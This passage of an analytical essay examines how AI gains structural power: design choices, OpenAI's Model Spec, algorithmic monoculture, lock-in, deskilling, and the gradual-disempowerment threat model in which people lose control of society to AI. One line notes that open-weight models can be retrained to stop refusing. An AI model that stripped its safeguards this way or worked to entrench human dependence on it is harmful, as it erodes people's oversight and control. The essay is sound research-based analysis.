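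A bigger difference is that a state's laws bind people who never agreed to them, whereas a provider's terms bind its customers by contract. The agency's drafts affect claimants only because the law gives force to the agency's decisions, so the AI system's authority comes from the institution that uses it. But the institution may come to depend on the system. According to *Infrastructural Capture*, a policy analysis from the Austrian research institute oiip, the US government increasingly performs core executive functions through private digital infrastructure, which shapes what the state can know, decide and carry out.

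Mann thought we could treat states as actors because they have elites with "a will to power". An AI provider has managers and shareholders, but the software itself has no staff whose interests could diverge from everyone else's. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which draws on Mann's later work, nevertheless treats AI as a fourth societal actor beside the state, enterprises and people. It argues that AI could in principle dominate all five kinds of power it lists: economic, epistemic (over knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical. At present, it finds AI's power most obvious in knowledge and narrative. This classification may help regulators anticipate where AI will upset existing balances of power, but it counts AI as an actor from the outset, so it cannot show whether AI has interests like those of Mann's elites.

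Mann's idea fits AI best when an organisation uses AI to extend its reach. It partly fits an AI provider, because many others rely on what the provider controls, but the provider cannot make law. It fits the software itself only if we stretch the idea of power to include carrying out decisions that nobody deliberately made. If the software has no interests, a person or company would have to carry out the exploitation in Mann's second stage.

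### What users get in return

Infrastructural power also gives people influence over whoever holds it. The courts, schools and tax offices through which a state reaches people also let them sue it, organise against it and demand something in return for their taxes. Users of AI have some influence over providers too, but it is very uneven.

A large customer has the most influence over the provider, because the provider needs its revenue and, by Emerson's rule, that need gives the customer power. Tan and Thelen (2026), in *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*, describe a handful of dominant cloud firms, which rent out computing over the internet, as a "choke point" in the economy. They also find that the firms' business model has moved from dominating partner companies towards collaborating with them. A benefits claimant has no such influence, because the agency is the provider's customer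 and the claimant has neither a contract with the provider nor a vote on how it runs the model.

Outside researchers could in principle give the public some influence by finding out how the systems behave, but many need the provider's help to do so. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* argues that companies shape who can produce credible knowledge about AI through the programmes that give researchers computing power and the terms on which outside software may send requests to a model. Citing earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, it adds that dependence on industry infrastructure puts pressure on researchers' independence even when nobody censors them.

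Citizens may have more influence through their governments. Ortiz Freuler (2025), in *Infrastructural power*, identifies six strategies that states use to assert control over the internet's physical and technical architecture, including breaking up key nodes and subsidising new connections that bypass certain nodes. A government could try similar measures on AI infrastructure, but they would be harder to use against a company that its own ministries could not work without.

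Orovitz Sanmartino is pessimistic about this route. He separates a technical and administrative side of infrastructural power from a political side that gives the state legitimacy, a subject Soifer was surprised Mann had neglected. Under digital capitalism, Orovitz Sanmartino argues, surveillance and data management strengthen the administrative side, while the algorithms that companies use to make money distort public debate and erode the political side. The state would then reach further into people's lives as their means of influencing it weakened, contrary to Mann's more hopeful expectation. The argument is theoretical, and its cases are illustrations rather than evidence.

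Mann's history of writing suggests that users could also take over the technique themselves. Open-weight models make this partly possible, but a deployer with its own copy of a large model still needs chips, electricity and people who can run it, whereas a Phoenician trader who had learned the alphabet needed little more than something to write on. If the deployer rents the computers from a cloud firm, it has replaced one supplier with another.

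## How can a technology's design settle political questions?

An AI provider makes many choices about how its model behaves before any customer uses it. The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that such choices can be political even when they look purely technical. He defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within them. He rejected the idea that technology develops by its own logic and then reshapes society. He also rejected the common reply that only the social system around a technology matters, because this would make the machines themselves irrelevant.

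Winner argued that a technology's design can settle a dispute that a different design would have settled differently. He also argued that some technologies require or favour a particular arrangement of authority however people build them.

### A machine for picking tomatoes

Winner's best example of a design that settled a dispute is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. Crews of farmworkers used to go through a field three or four times, picking the tomatoes that were ripe each time. The harvester went through once, cutting the plants and shaking the fruit loose. It handled tomatoes roughly, so researchers bred harder varieties, which were also less tasty. The machine saved about five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand.

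Each harvester cost more than $50,000, so buying one made sense only for very large growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even though the harvest grew substantially. Winner cites an estimate that mechanisation had eliminated about 32,000 jobs in the industry by the late 1970s.

Nobody seems to have planned this. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner blamed a longer history of publicly funded agricultural colleges doing research that tended to suit big farm businesses. Lawyers for a group that included farmworkers sued the university for spending public money to benefit a few private interests. The university replied that, by this reasoning, it would have to give up all research with any potential practical use.

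Comparing the number of growers before and after the machine's arrival cannot separate its effect from that of other changes in farming. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the design. A cheaper machine, or a cooperative that shared one, might have kept more small growers in business. But that possibility supports Winner's point that people choose a technology's features as well as whether to adopt it, and that both choices affect who gains. He thought people had the most freedom to choose when they first introduced a technology, before investment and habit had fixed their choices.

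### The low bridges of Long Island

The evidence for Winner's most famous example is weaker. He wrote that Robert Moses, who built New York's parks and highways for decades, had about 200 overpasses on Long Island built low to keep buses off his parkways. This would have made it harder for poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, to reach his park at Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, objected that the story rested on two interviews, that American parkways generally banned buses anyway, and that people could reach the beaches by other routes.

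The historian Thomas Campanella later compared the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on three similar parkways. Clearances on the Southern State averaged 2.73 metres eastbound, against 2.94 to 3.13 metres on the others, according to figures Braverman (2017) quotes in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* concludes from this and other evidence that Moses probably did intend to keep people out. However, the buses Winner described were twelve feet (3.66 metres) tall, too tall for the average bridge on any of the four roads. The measurements are therefore better evidence of what Moses wanted than of whether his bridges changed who got to the beach.

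Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper then called the Moses story an urban legend whose truth nobody could ever settle. Joerges (1999) replied in *Scams Cannot be Busted* that his case did not depend on Moses's intentions. He doubted that Winner's claim held for any artefact, and proposed looking for the power of things in the words of the people who speak for them. *The Public Thing* accepts Joerges's correction of the history but maintains that artefacts can have political consequences, whether or not anyone intends them. That seems right, because officials can repeal a rule against buses in an afternoon, but they would have to rebuild a bridge that blocks buses.

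### What a writing assistant does by default

Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) extend the discussion from Moses's bridges to social media algorithms. AI writing assistants are easier to study than bridges because experimenters can compare people with and without one.

In two experiments with more than 2,500 participants, Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his colleagues asked people to write short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote unaided, while others had an AI assistant that suggested ways to finish their sentences and was set up to favour one side. Participants then rated their own view on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had the assistant, including people who accepted none of its suggestions, were almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided, as Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on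 social issues*. About three quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning them that AI can make mistakes did little to reduce its influence.

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens, based on 19 interviews and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. People often read a suggestion before they had finished working out their own ideas, then developed the suggestion. They felt in full control because they could always change the text.

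These two experiments show what a developer could do on purpose. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested three ordinary models without adding a bias. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. For each proposal, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote another version from the person's paragraph, bullet points or numerical rating. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

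About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might have been involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme.

Röttger and colleagues tried several remedies. Warning the writers made no reliable difference, and neither did telling the model to preserve the writer's position. In a third method, the model produced several drafts, and software picked the one it predicted would look closest to the writer's own view. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%. People liked to sound confident, and more confident-sounding text also tended to sound more extreme.

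Röttger and colleagues think the distortion most likely arises because developers train models to produce text that human raters prefer. This resembles the harvester more than the bridges, because no developer has to want more extreme politics for it to happen. But a developer that corrected the distortion might lose users to a rival that did not.

An effect of 4.5 points is small for any one paragraph. The writers also had little at stake, and the models date from 2025. This effect is influence rather than structural power by the three conditions set out earlier, because someone who dislikes the assistant can write without it. That would change if an employer expected everyone to work at the speed the assistant allows.

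### Rules of behaviour as design

Developers also make some of these choices openly. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

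Few people would object to any of these, but people's intentions conflict, so the Spec also has to settle whose instructions count. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries. Developers who build applications direct the model within those boundaries, and users direct it within the limits set by both OpenAI and the developers, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

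Suppose the benefits agency wants fewer appeals, so it tells its drafting system to leave the right of appeal out of rejection letters. Claimants would want to know about that right. Whether the letters mention it depends on whether the provider trained the model to follow such instructions or to include the right regardless. The provider has therefore settled the matter for every agency that uses the model, before anyone applies for benefits.

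A provider cannot stay out of political questions by having its model decline to discuss them. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec acknowledged that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. Companies also differ in how their models handle these questions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that people who had talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 got substantially more neutral answers than any of five other models would have given them.

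Winner compared new technologies to acts of legislation because both create a lasting framework. The comparison suits OpenAI's Model Spec, whose rules outsiders can at least read. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples had answers too obvious to show what OpenAI wanted in hard cases.

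People can usually vote for someone who will change a law they live under, but users of a model have no such vote. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes control of AI being "concentrated in the hands of a few", yet OpenAI sets the limits within which everyone else may direct its models. The Model Spec also describes only what the company is aiming for. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The design that affects people is therefore the trained model, and they can find out how it behaves only by testing it.

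### Technologies that need a certain kind of authority

The harvester, the writing assistants and the Model Spec could all have been different. Winner thought some technologies are much less flexible, and he began with an argument Friedrich Engels made against the anarchists in 1872. Engels asked his readers to imagine that a revolution had given the factories to the workers. In a cotton mill, the cotton would still have to go through a series of operations at a pace set by the steam engine, so the workers would still have to keep regular hours and obey whoever coordinated the work. Engels concluded that the machinery of a big factory was "much more despotic" than small capitalists had ever been.

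Engels made a strong claim, that the technology requires a form of authority in practice. A weaker claim is that a technology is strongly compatible with some social arrangement but could work without it. Winner also asked whether the arrangement is internal, among the people who operate the technology, or external, in the society around them. This gives four possible claims, which need different evidence:

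| | Among the people who operate it | In the wider society |
|---|---|---|
| **Requires** | A cotton mill cannot run unless its workers obey a common timetable | Widespread use of plutonium as fuel would force the state to watch its citizens more closely |
| **Strongly compatible with** | Railways work well under a hierarchy of managers | Solar power suits communities that govern themselves |

Winner's clearest case is the atom bomb, which is so lethal that those who hold it need a strict chain of command under any kind of government. This does not imply that the whole country must be run the same way, but Winner thought democracies had to work to stop such habits of command from spreading.

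Most cases are less clear. The historian Alfred Chandler argued that railways needed a large administrative hierarchy because small family firms could not coordinate trains, track and repairs over long distances. Others pointed to worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia and assembly teams in Sweden as signs that industry could be organized differently. Winner thought the evidence showed that many large systems were highly compatible with central control, but he left open whether they required it, which was harder to establish. A requirement may also apply only some of the time. At sea, a ship may need a captain whom everyone obeys, but in dock it needs only a caretaker.

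### Does frontier AI require central control?

Training a frontier model is the stage that most resembles Engels's mill. Thousands of chips have to work together on one job, and somebody has to decide what data to use and when to stop. So training probably requires a well-coordinated, well-funded organisation. That organisation could in principle be a government or a group of universities instead of a private company, and there could be more than a few of them. The cost of training makes concentration likely, as the harvester's price did, but this supports only the weaker claim.

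Central provision suits the use of AI but isn't required for it. A hospital or ministry can run its own copy of an open-weight model without asking anyone's permission. It gives up some capability but not most of it, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. Many organisations still prefer to rent a model from a provider, which saves them buying and maintaining the hardware. Those that run their own copy still depend on somebody to train and publish the next model.

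The argument that AI requires central control is stronger when it is based on safety. Suppose a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. A provider that runs the model on its own computers can block such requests, monitor for suspicious use and withdraw the model if these measures fail. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this. Users can retrain their copies so that they no longer refuse, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

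Winner described a similar argument about plutonium. If nuclear plants used it widely as fuel, thieves might steal some, and governments would feel justified in using wiretaps and informers to prevent thefts or recover stolen plutonium. Controls on AI could likewise extend to society at large, for example if providers had to monitor everyone's conversations to catch the few people planning an attack.

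But the safety argument applies only to models that are dangerous enough, and only if people cannot prevent the harm at some other point, such as the sale of laboratory materials. It also doesn't settle who should have control. A public body might guard the weights as well as a company could, and a company might exaggerate the danger to keep out competitors. Winner noticed that people in such debates tend to let practical necessity override other values, such as the right of those affected to take part in decisions. Each claim that a model needs central control therefore needs its own evidence, since the claim can be false of a less capable model from the same company.

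### When every door has the same lock

Separate institutions can also end up making the same decisions without central control because they use the same model. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so about 32 people get no offer. If all five use one model in the same way, they make the same mistakes, and 20,000 people get no offer. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so nobody could detect the difference by auditing one employer.

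Real cases fall between these extremes. Human recruiters share prejudices too, so their mistakes were never fully independent. And employers that use the same model may give it different instructions or apply different standards to its scores.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lead a group of firms to make worse choices overall, even if it is more accurate than the method each firm would otherwise have used. A good applicant whom one firm overlooks may get a job at another that makes different mistakes, and a shared algorithm removes some of these second chances. Toups and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, they found some people whose data every available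 system misclassified. When one system improved, most of the benefit went to people whom another system already classified correctly. These tests did not track people looking for work.

The systems in that study came from different suppliers, so monoculture can arise even when people don't all buy from the same one. Röttger and colleagues found something similar in writing. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT come from competing companies, but no two of them significantly distorted readers' impressions in opposite directions on any measure. AI help also made writers seem more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. These results do not show that the three models would reject the same job applicants, but they are a reason to test for that before relying on competition to provide variety.

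Monoculture can give a model structural power over people even if no institution depends on it much. Any of the five employers could stop using the model tomorrow and go back to reading applications, but the applicants cannot make that choice for them. On Emerson's account, an applicant's ability to go elsewhere limits an employer's power over them. The 20,000 people whom the model rejects cannot turn to the other four employers, because those employers use the same model.

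## How does reliance on an AI system become hard to undo?

The five employers that reject the same applicants could all stop using their shared model tomorrow, but in five years that may no longer be true. Embedding means building procedures, software, jobs and skills around a system on the assumption that it will stay. This raises the exit cost, which is the money, time and output that users would lose by removing or replacing the system. Lock-in begins when the exit cost is so high that users stay with a technology they would not choose if they were starting over.

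Typically, an organisation adopts a system because it helps, then redesigns its procedures around it and connects other software to it. Skills fade and experienced staff leave. Alternatives disappear, and rivals that use the system put pressure on others to adopt it. Researchers have measured the initial gain from AI and have begun to measure the loss of skill, with mixed results. The evidence for the other steps comes mainly from older technologies such as railways, typewriters and power stations.

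### A gain worth having

Colonoscopy provides evidence on both the gain and the loss. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software uses AI to point out possible polyps during the examination. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through about 5,000 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again.

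Seven of the doctors were relatively inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9% of patients before they had the software and in 39.5% with it. The rate for the six experienced doctors went from 28.3% to 26.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The inexperienced doctors therefore had a good reason to use the software. But they also had the most left to learn, so the software gave the most help to doctors who were still developing the skill to work without it. At this point, a clinic can easily stop using the software and carry on as before.

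### Rebuilding the work around the tool

A new tool often achieves little until people change the work around it. If a benefits agency receives a draft decision in seconds but the draft then sits in somebody's tray for three weeks, claimants hardly notice the improvement. The agency therefore has a reason to eliminate that delay, and perhaps the checks that went with it.

The historian of technology Thomas Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, retells Lynn White's account of medieval peasants who moved into northern Europe, found wet, heavy soil and adopted a wheeled plough that took eight oxen to pull. Few of them owned that many, so they pooled their animals, combined their land into large open fields and let a village council coordinate the planting. A peasant who later wanted to return to the old light plough would also have had to get his own field back.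 Hughes thought White gave technology too much credit as a cause, and White knew of many exceptions. But the example shows how far people may reorganise property and authority to suit a tool.

It is harder to say how far organisations have done this for AI. *The Digital Gorilla* states that public agencies increasingly rely on AI to generate, interpret and carry out policy, but it uses this claim as a premise for a legal argument and does not measure how much agencies rely on AI.

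Once the procedures have changed, other equipment has to fit them. Railways show how long this can preserve an early choice. George Stephenson built the first modern railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had used that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, according to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, but more than half of the world's railway routes still use Stephenson's. None of his equipment remains in use, but new track has to fit the existing trains and new trains have to fit the existing track, because railways almost never replace both at once.

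Software can have the same problem. Suppose the agency's payment program reads the claimant's income from one field in the AI system's draft, and its appeals program reads the reasons from another. A replacement would have to supply both fields. Language models are easier to replace than railway track in one respect: they take in and produce ordinary text, so a competitor's model can often accept the same request. But it may answer differently, so the agency would have to test every program that uses the answers. This is an inference from how such systems work and from the older cases.

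### Do people lose the skill?

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through reliance on a tool. The best-known evidence that AI causes it comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI detection software and in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 patients after (22.4%).

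That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It matters because patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to develop cancer later. But the researchers used existing records and did not assign anyone at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, notes that the season, a longer trend or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. For instance, if doctors used the software on the patients most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. After the researchers adjusted for recorded differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The review treats the result as an early signal and found no other study that measured deskilling directly.

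The Norwegian trial found no such loss, and no lasting improvement either. After the researchers took the software away, the experienced doctors found a polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 27.2% of patients, against 28.3% at the start. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between individual doctors.

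This trial has weaknesses too. It had no comparison group that never used the software, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The doctors presumably knew they would work without the software again, which may have kept them in practice. Across all 13 doctors, before adjustment for patients, the results are compatible with anything from 18% lower odds of finding a polyp to 11% higher odds. The trial is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but it does not rule out a smaller one. The two studies also counted different kinds of growth.

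A third study points the other way from the Polish one. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later independent work than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors in total, so a difference in talent could account for the result.

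Doctors who use detection software for a few months may therefore lose skill, but the question has not been settled. The evidence is even less informative about offices where AI drafts the decisions. Doctors using detection software still steer the camera and look at the screen, so they keep practising much of the task. A caseworker who approves finished drafts may stop practising the most important part of the job, working out the decision from the file.

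An organisation can also lose a skill without anyone forgetting it, when experienced people retire and their successors learn to do the job with the system. Each successor may be competent at the job as it now exists. Colonoscopy trials could not detect this loss, because they follow individual doctors and not the workforce.

### When the alternatives disappear

An organisation that can no longer do the work itself can still stop using an AI system if it can buy the service elsewhere, but that depends on what everybody else has chosen. In 1892 Chicago had 20 competing electricity suppliers. *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, by Hirsh and Sovacool, describes how the entrepreneur Samuel Insull had combined them into a virtual monopoly by 1907, using large steam turbines and a type of current that he could send over long distances. Bigger turbines made cheaper electricity, so small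 suppliers had little chance of competing.

London had access to the same technology but, for political reasons, kept 65 electrical utilities that used 10 different frequencies. Local authorities could not regulate a system that spread beyond their boundaries, and Parliament's laws protected those authorities. Hughes remarks that a Londoner might toast bread with one kind of electricity and read in the evening with another. Londoners also paid more for electricity and used less of it. Alternatives can therefore survive if a government protects them, but somebody has to bear the cost.

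The economist Brian Arthur showed how alternatives can disappear even when many people prefer them. He set out a model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published a later version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and each adopts technology A or B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because experience leads to better versions.

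For someone who naturally prefers B, the values are:

value of A = a + s × (number of people who have adopted A)

value of B = b + s × (number of people who have adopted B)

Here b is larger than a, and s is the benefit that each extra adopter brings. The person chooses A once its value is higher, which happens when:

A's lead in adopters > (b − a) / s

Suppose the preference for B is worth 10 and each extra adopter adds 0.5 to an option's value. Dividing 10 by 0.5 gives 20, so people who prefer B choose A once A leads by more than 20 adopters. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so it is also 20 in a numerical example that Puffert adapts from Arthur, where the preference is worth 2 and each adopter adds 0.1.

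Once A passes the threshold, every new adopter chooses it, so its lead keeps growing. Arthur proved that one technology or the other must eventually get this far ahead. Which one does depends on the order in which people happen to arrive. If the threshold is a lead of 20 adopters for either technology, one that gets 10 ahead by luck has about a three in four chance of taking the whole market.

A subsidy for B becomes less effective as A pulls ahead. When A leads by 30 adopters, that lead is worth 15 to a person whose preference for B is worth 10, so a subsidy of just over 5 would win that person back. When A leads by 100, the subsidy would have to exceed 40.

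Arthur's assumptions don't fit the competition between AI providers very well. In the 1983 version, nobody owns either technology or sets its price, and people keep whichever one they choose. But AI providers own their models and cut prices to attract customers, who may switch. Arthur also showed that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of further adoption run out.

The model may apply better to the choice between AI and trained people. Arthur gives the example of road and rail freight, each of which costs less per ton as traffic grows. If customers move to the roads, the railway's cost per ton rises, which drives away more customers. Similarly, if most agencies used AI drafts, colleges might close their courses for caseworkers, and an agency that still wanted to decide claims by hand would have to train its own. Deciding claims by hand would then cost that agency more than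 it did before anyone adopted AI. Arthur's mechanism makes this plausible, but it is still a prediction.

### Pressure on those who hold back

People who don't want a technology may adopt it because others have. New railways nearly always chose the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers wanted a different one, to avoid having to transfer passengers and freight at the junction. Similarly, employers bought typewriters with the QWERTY layout because typists knew it, and typists learned it because employers had those typewriters.

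Competition on cost can keep companies reliant on AI even when they don't need to be compatible with one another. Californian tomato growers who could not afford a harvester had to sell at prices set by those who could, and most left the business. A company that keeps more staff than its rivals so that it can work without AI is in a similar position, because it pays for them every month but benefits only if the AI fails. Researchers have not yet established how strong this pressure is for AI, but it should be weaker where customers will pay for human service.

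### Technological momentum

Arthur's model includes only adopters. Hughes gave more attention to everyone who makes a living from a technology, and he called the result momentum. A large technological system has a mass of machines, organisations and attitudes that tend, in a phrase Hirsh and Sovacool quote, "to maintain their steady growth and direction".

American electricity companies are their main example. Bankers earned money by financing new power stations and manufacturers by equipping them, while universities set up degrees to train the engineers. Customers were happy because the price of a kilowatt-hour fell from 544 cents in 1892 to 10 cents in 1970, in 2004 money. Even regulation helped the companies. Insull had argued in 1898 that government oversight would make his companies look legitimate and let them borrow more cheaply. The regulators had small budgets and enjoyed the prestige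 of a successful industry, and they seldom interfered.

Hughes thought a system with momentum could still be stopped, and the electricity companies eventually lost theirs. By the 1960s and 1970s, their largest turbines had become unreliable and their efficiency had stopped improving. The energy crisis of 1973 then raised the price of fuel. In 1978 Congress passed a law with an obscure section that encouraged small power plants, which turned out to compete well with the big ones. This led legislators to ask why the companies needed a protected monopoly. The reversal came after more than half a century of growth, and it took a technical failure, an economic shock and a law whose consequences few people foresaw. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting's *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* therefore adds later phases to Hughes's account, in which a mature system may change shape, meet opposition or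 shrink.

Momentum can keep an AI system in place even when the organisation using it could stop without too much expense or disruption. If the benefits agency tried to drop its system, the provider, the consultants who installed it and the managers who built careers on it would all have reasons to object. They need not conspire, and some may sincerely believe that the system serves claimants better.

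### Is harmful lock-in rare?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, think writers on lock-in have greatly exaggerated its harm. They accept that early choices persist, which economists call path dependence, but argue that persistence alone is no sign of a mistake. They illustrate this with the contest between two video recorder formats, VHS and Beta, which VHS won. If the two were equally good, the outcome did no harm. If Beta later proved better but nobody could have known, people may regret the choice, but they made it sensibly. The market failed only if a better option was known and there was a feasible way to reach it. Liebowitz and Margolis call these first-, second- and third-degree path dependence, and doubt that the third ever happens on any scale. (They also deny that Beta was better.)

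They argue that if everybody would gain by moving to B, its owner can profit by selling it below cost to early adopters and recovering the money later. The larger the waste from not switching, the more someone can earn by ending it. If switching would cost more than it is worth, they consider staying put efficient.

The favourite example of lock-in was the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David had argued that it survived because of its head start, even though August Dvorak's rival layout was much faster. Liebowitz and Margolis found the experiments favouring Dvorak's layout dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they concluded that claims of harmful lock-in in private markets had no empirical support.

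David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that this reasoning is circular. Because nobody has profited by switching to a better option, the sceptics conclude that none exists, which assumes that markets correct their own failures. A profitable choice for one firm, given what everyone else uses, may not be the best choice for all of them together. David also asked why only believers in lock-in should have to measure the loss it causes, when the sceptics had never shown that the loss was small.

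Puffert agrees with Liebowitz and Margolis that forward-looking sellers steer markets, but argues that in most of the disputed cases nobody could foresee which technology would turn out better. Puffert adds that economists who ask only about total efficiency overlook who wins and who loses.

The evidence about keyboards and video recorders favors Liebowitz and Margolis. Their objection does less to weaken the argument that reliance creates structural power, because dependence does not require anyone to have made an avoidable mistake. An agency that chose sensibly, given what it knew, may find five years later that the price has tripled and that it still cannot leave. Liebowitz and Margolis would class this as second-degree path dependence and see no market failure in it, but the provider still has power over the agency.

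The profit argument is also weaker when the alternative is an organisation's own staff. Beta had an owner with money to promote it, but hardly anyone outside the agency would profit much from persuading it to keep 200 caseworkers practised at the work. And because the agency is a public body, it would not go bankrupt if it chose badly. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves wrote in 1998 that less was known about path dependence outside markets.

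### The benefits agency, year by year

The first version of the benefits agency example assumed that 80 of the agency's 200 caseworkers remained after five years and that each could still decide 500 claims a year unaided. A less optimistic version follows the steps above and ends with 60 caseworkers, only 20 of whom can decide a claim from scratch. Fallback capacity is the share of its work that the agency could still do if it switched the system off.

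| | Caseworkers | Able to decide claims unaided | Claims a year without the system | Fallback capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before adoption** | 200 | 200 | 100,000 | 100% |
| **Year 1** | 200 | 200 | 100,000 | 100% |
| **Year 2** | 170 | 160 | 80,000 | 80% |
| **Year 3** | 130 | 100 | 50,000 | 50% |
| **Year 4** | 90 | 50 | 25,000 | 25% |
| **Year 5** | 60 | 20 | 10,000 | 10% |

In the first year, the agency buys the system to shorten a queue, and it does. In the second year, the agency redesigns its forms to suit the system's drafts, promises claimants an answer within ten days and leaves some vacancies unfilled. In the third, its technicians connect the payment and appeals programs to the system. By the fourth, the agency has dropped its course on deciding claims from scratch because new staff never do it. Of its 90 caseworkers, 40 either never learned how or are badly out of practice.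 In the fifth, the firm that used to supply temporary caseworkers closes for lack of business. The ministry notices that other agencies spend less per claim and cuts this agency's budget to match theirs.

The agency could handle only 10,000 claims by hand, because only 20 of its 60 caseworkers can do that work, at 500 claims each. A manager who looked only at staff numbers might expect 30,000, since 60 is 30% of the original 200. To get back to full capacity, the agency would have to retrain the other 40 and hire and train another 140. Only the 20 could teach them, and they would also have to decide all the claims in the meantime.

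None of these steps required the system to have goals. A printed book has no goals, but if the agency had instead bought one that contained the system's draft for every possible claim and was just as quick to consult, the queue would still have got shorter, the managers would still have left the vacancies unfilled, and the agency would still have ended the fifth year with a fallback capacity of 10%.

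The people involved did have goals, such as paying claimants sooner and staying within budget, and the provider wanted to keep a customer. The provider could have sped up the process on purpose, for instance by making the agency's records hard to move to another system, but in this example it only had to supply a product that worked.

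## Could many useful deployments add up to a loss of human influence?

A country could survive having one benefits agency that cannot work without AI, but it would be far more vulnerable if most of its companies, media and ministries couldn't either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could then permanently lose their influence over society without any AI system trying to take it. The paper calls this an existential catastrophe because people could not regain their influence and might eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

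### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "aligned" for institutions as well as for AI systems. An economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. Their argument has six claims:

1. The economy, culture and the state are fairly well aligned at present, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human labour and thought.
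3. As AI takes over that labour and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. All three already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Each affects the others, so when one drifts away from what people want, it can pull the others with it.
6. If all three drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence what happens.

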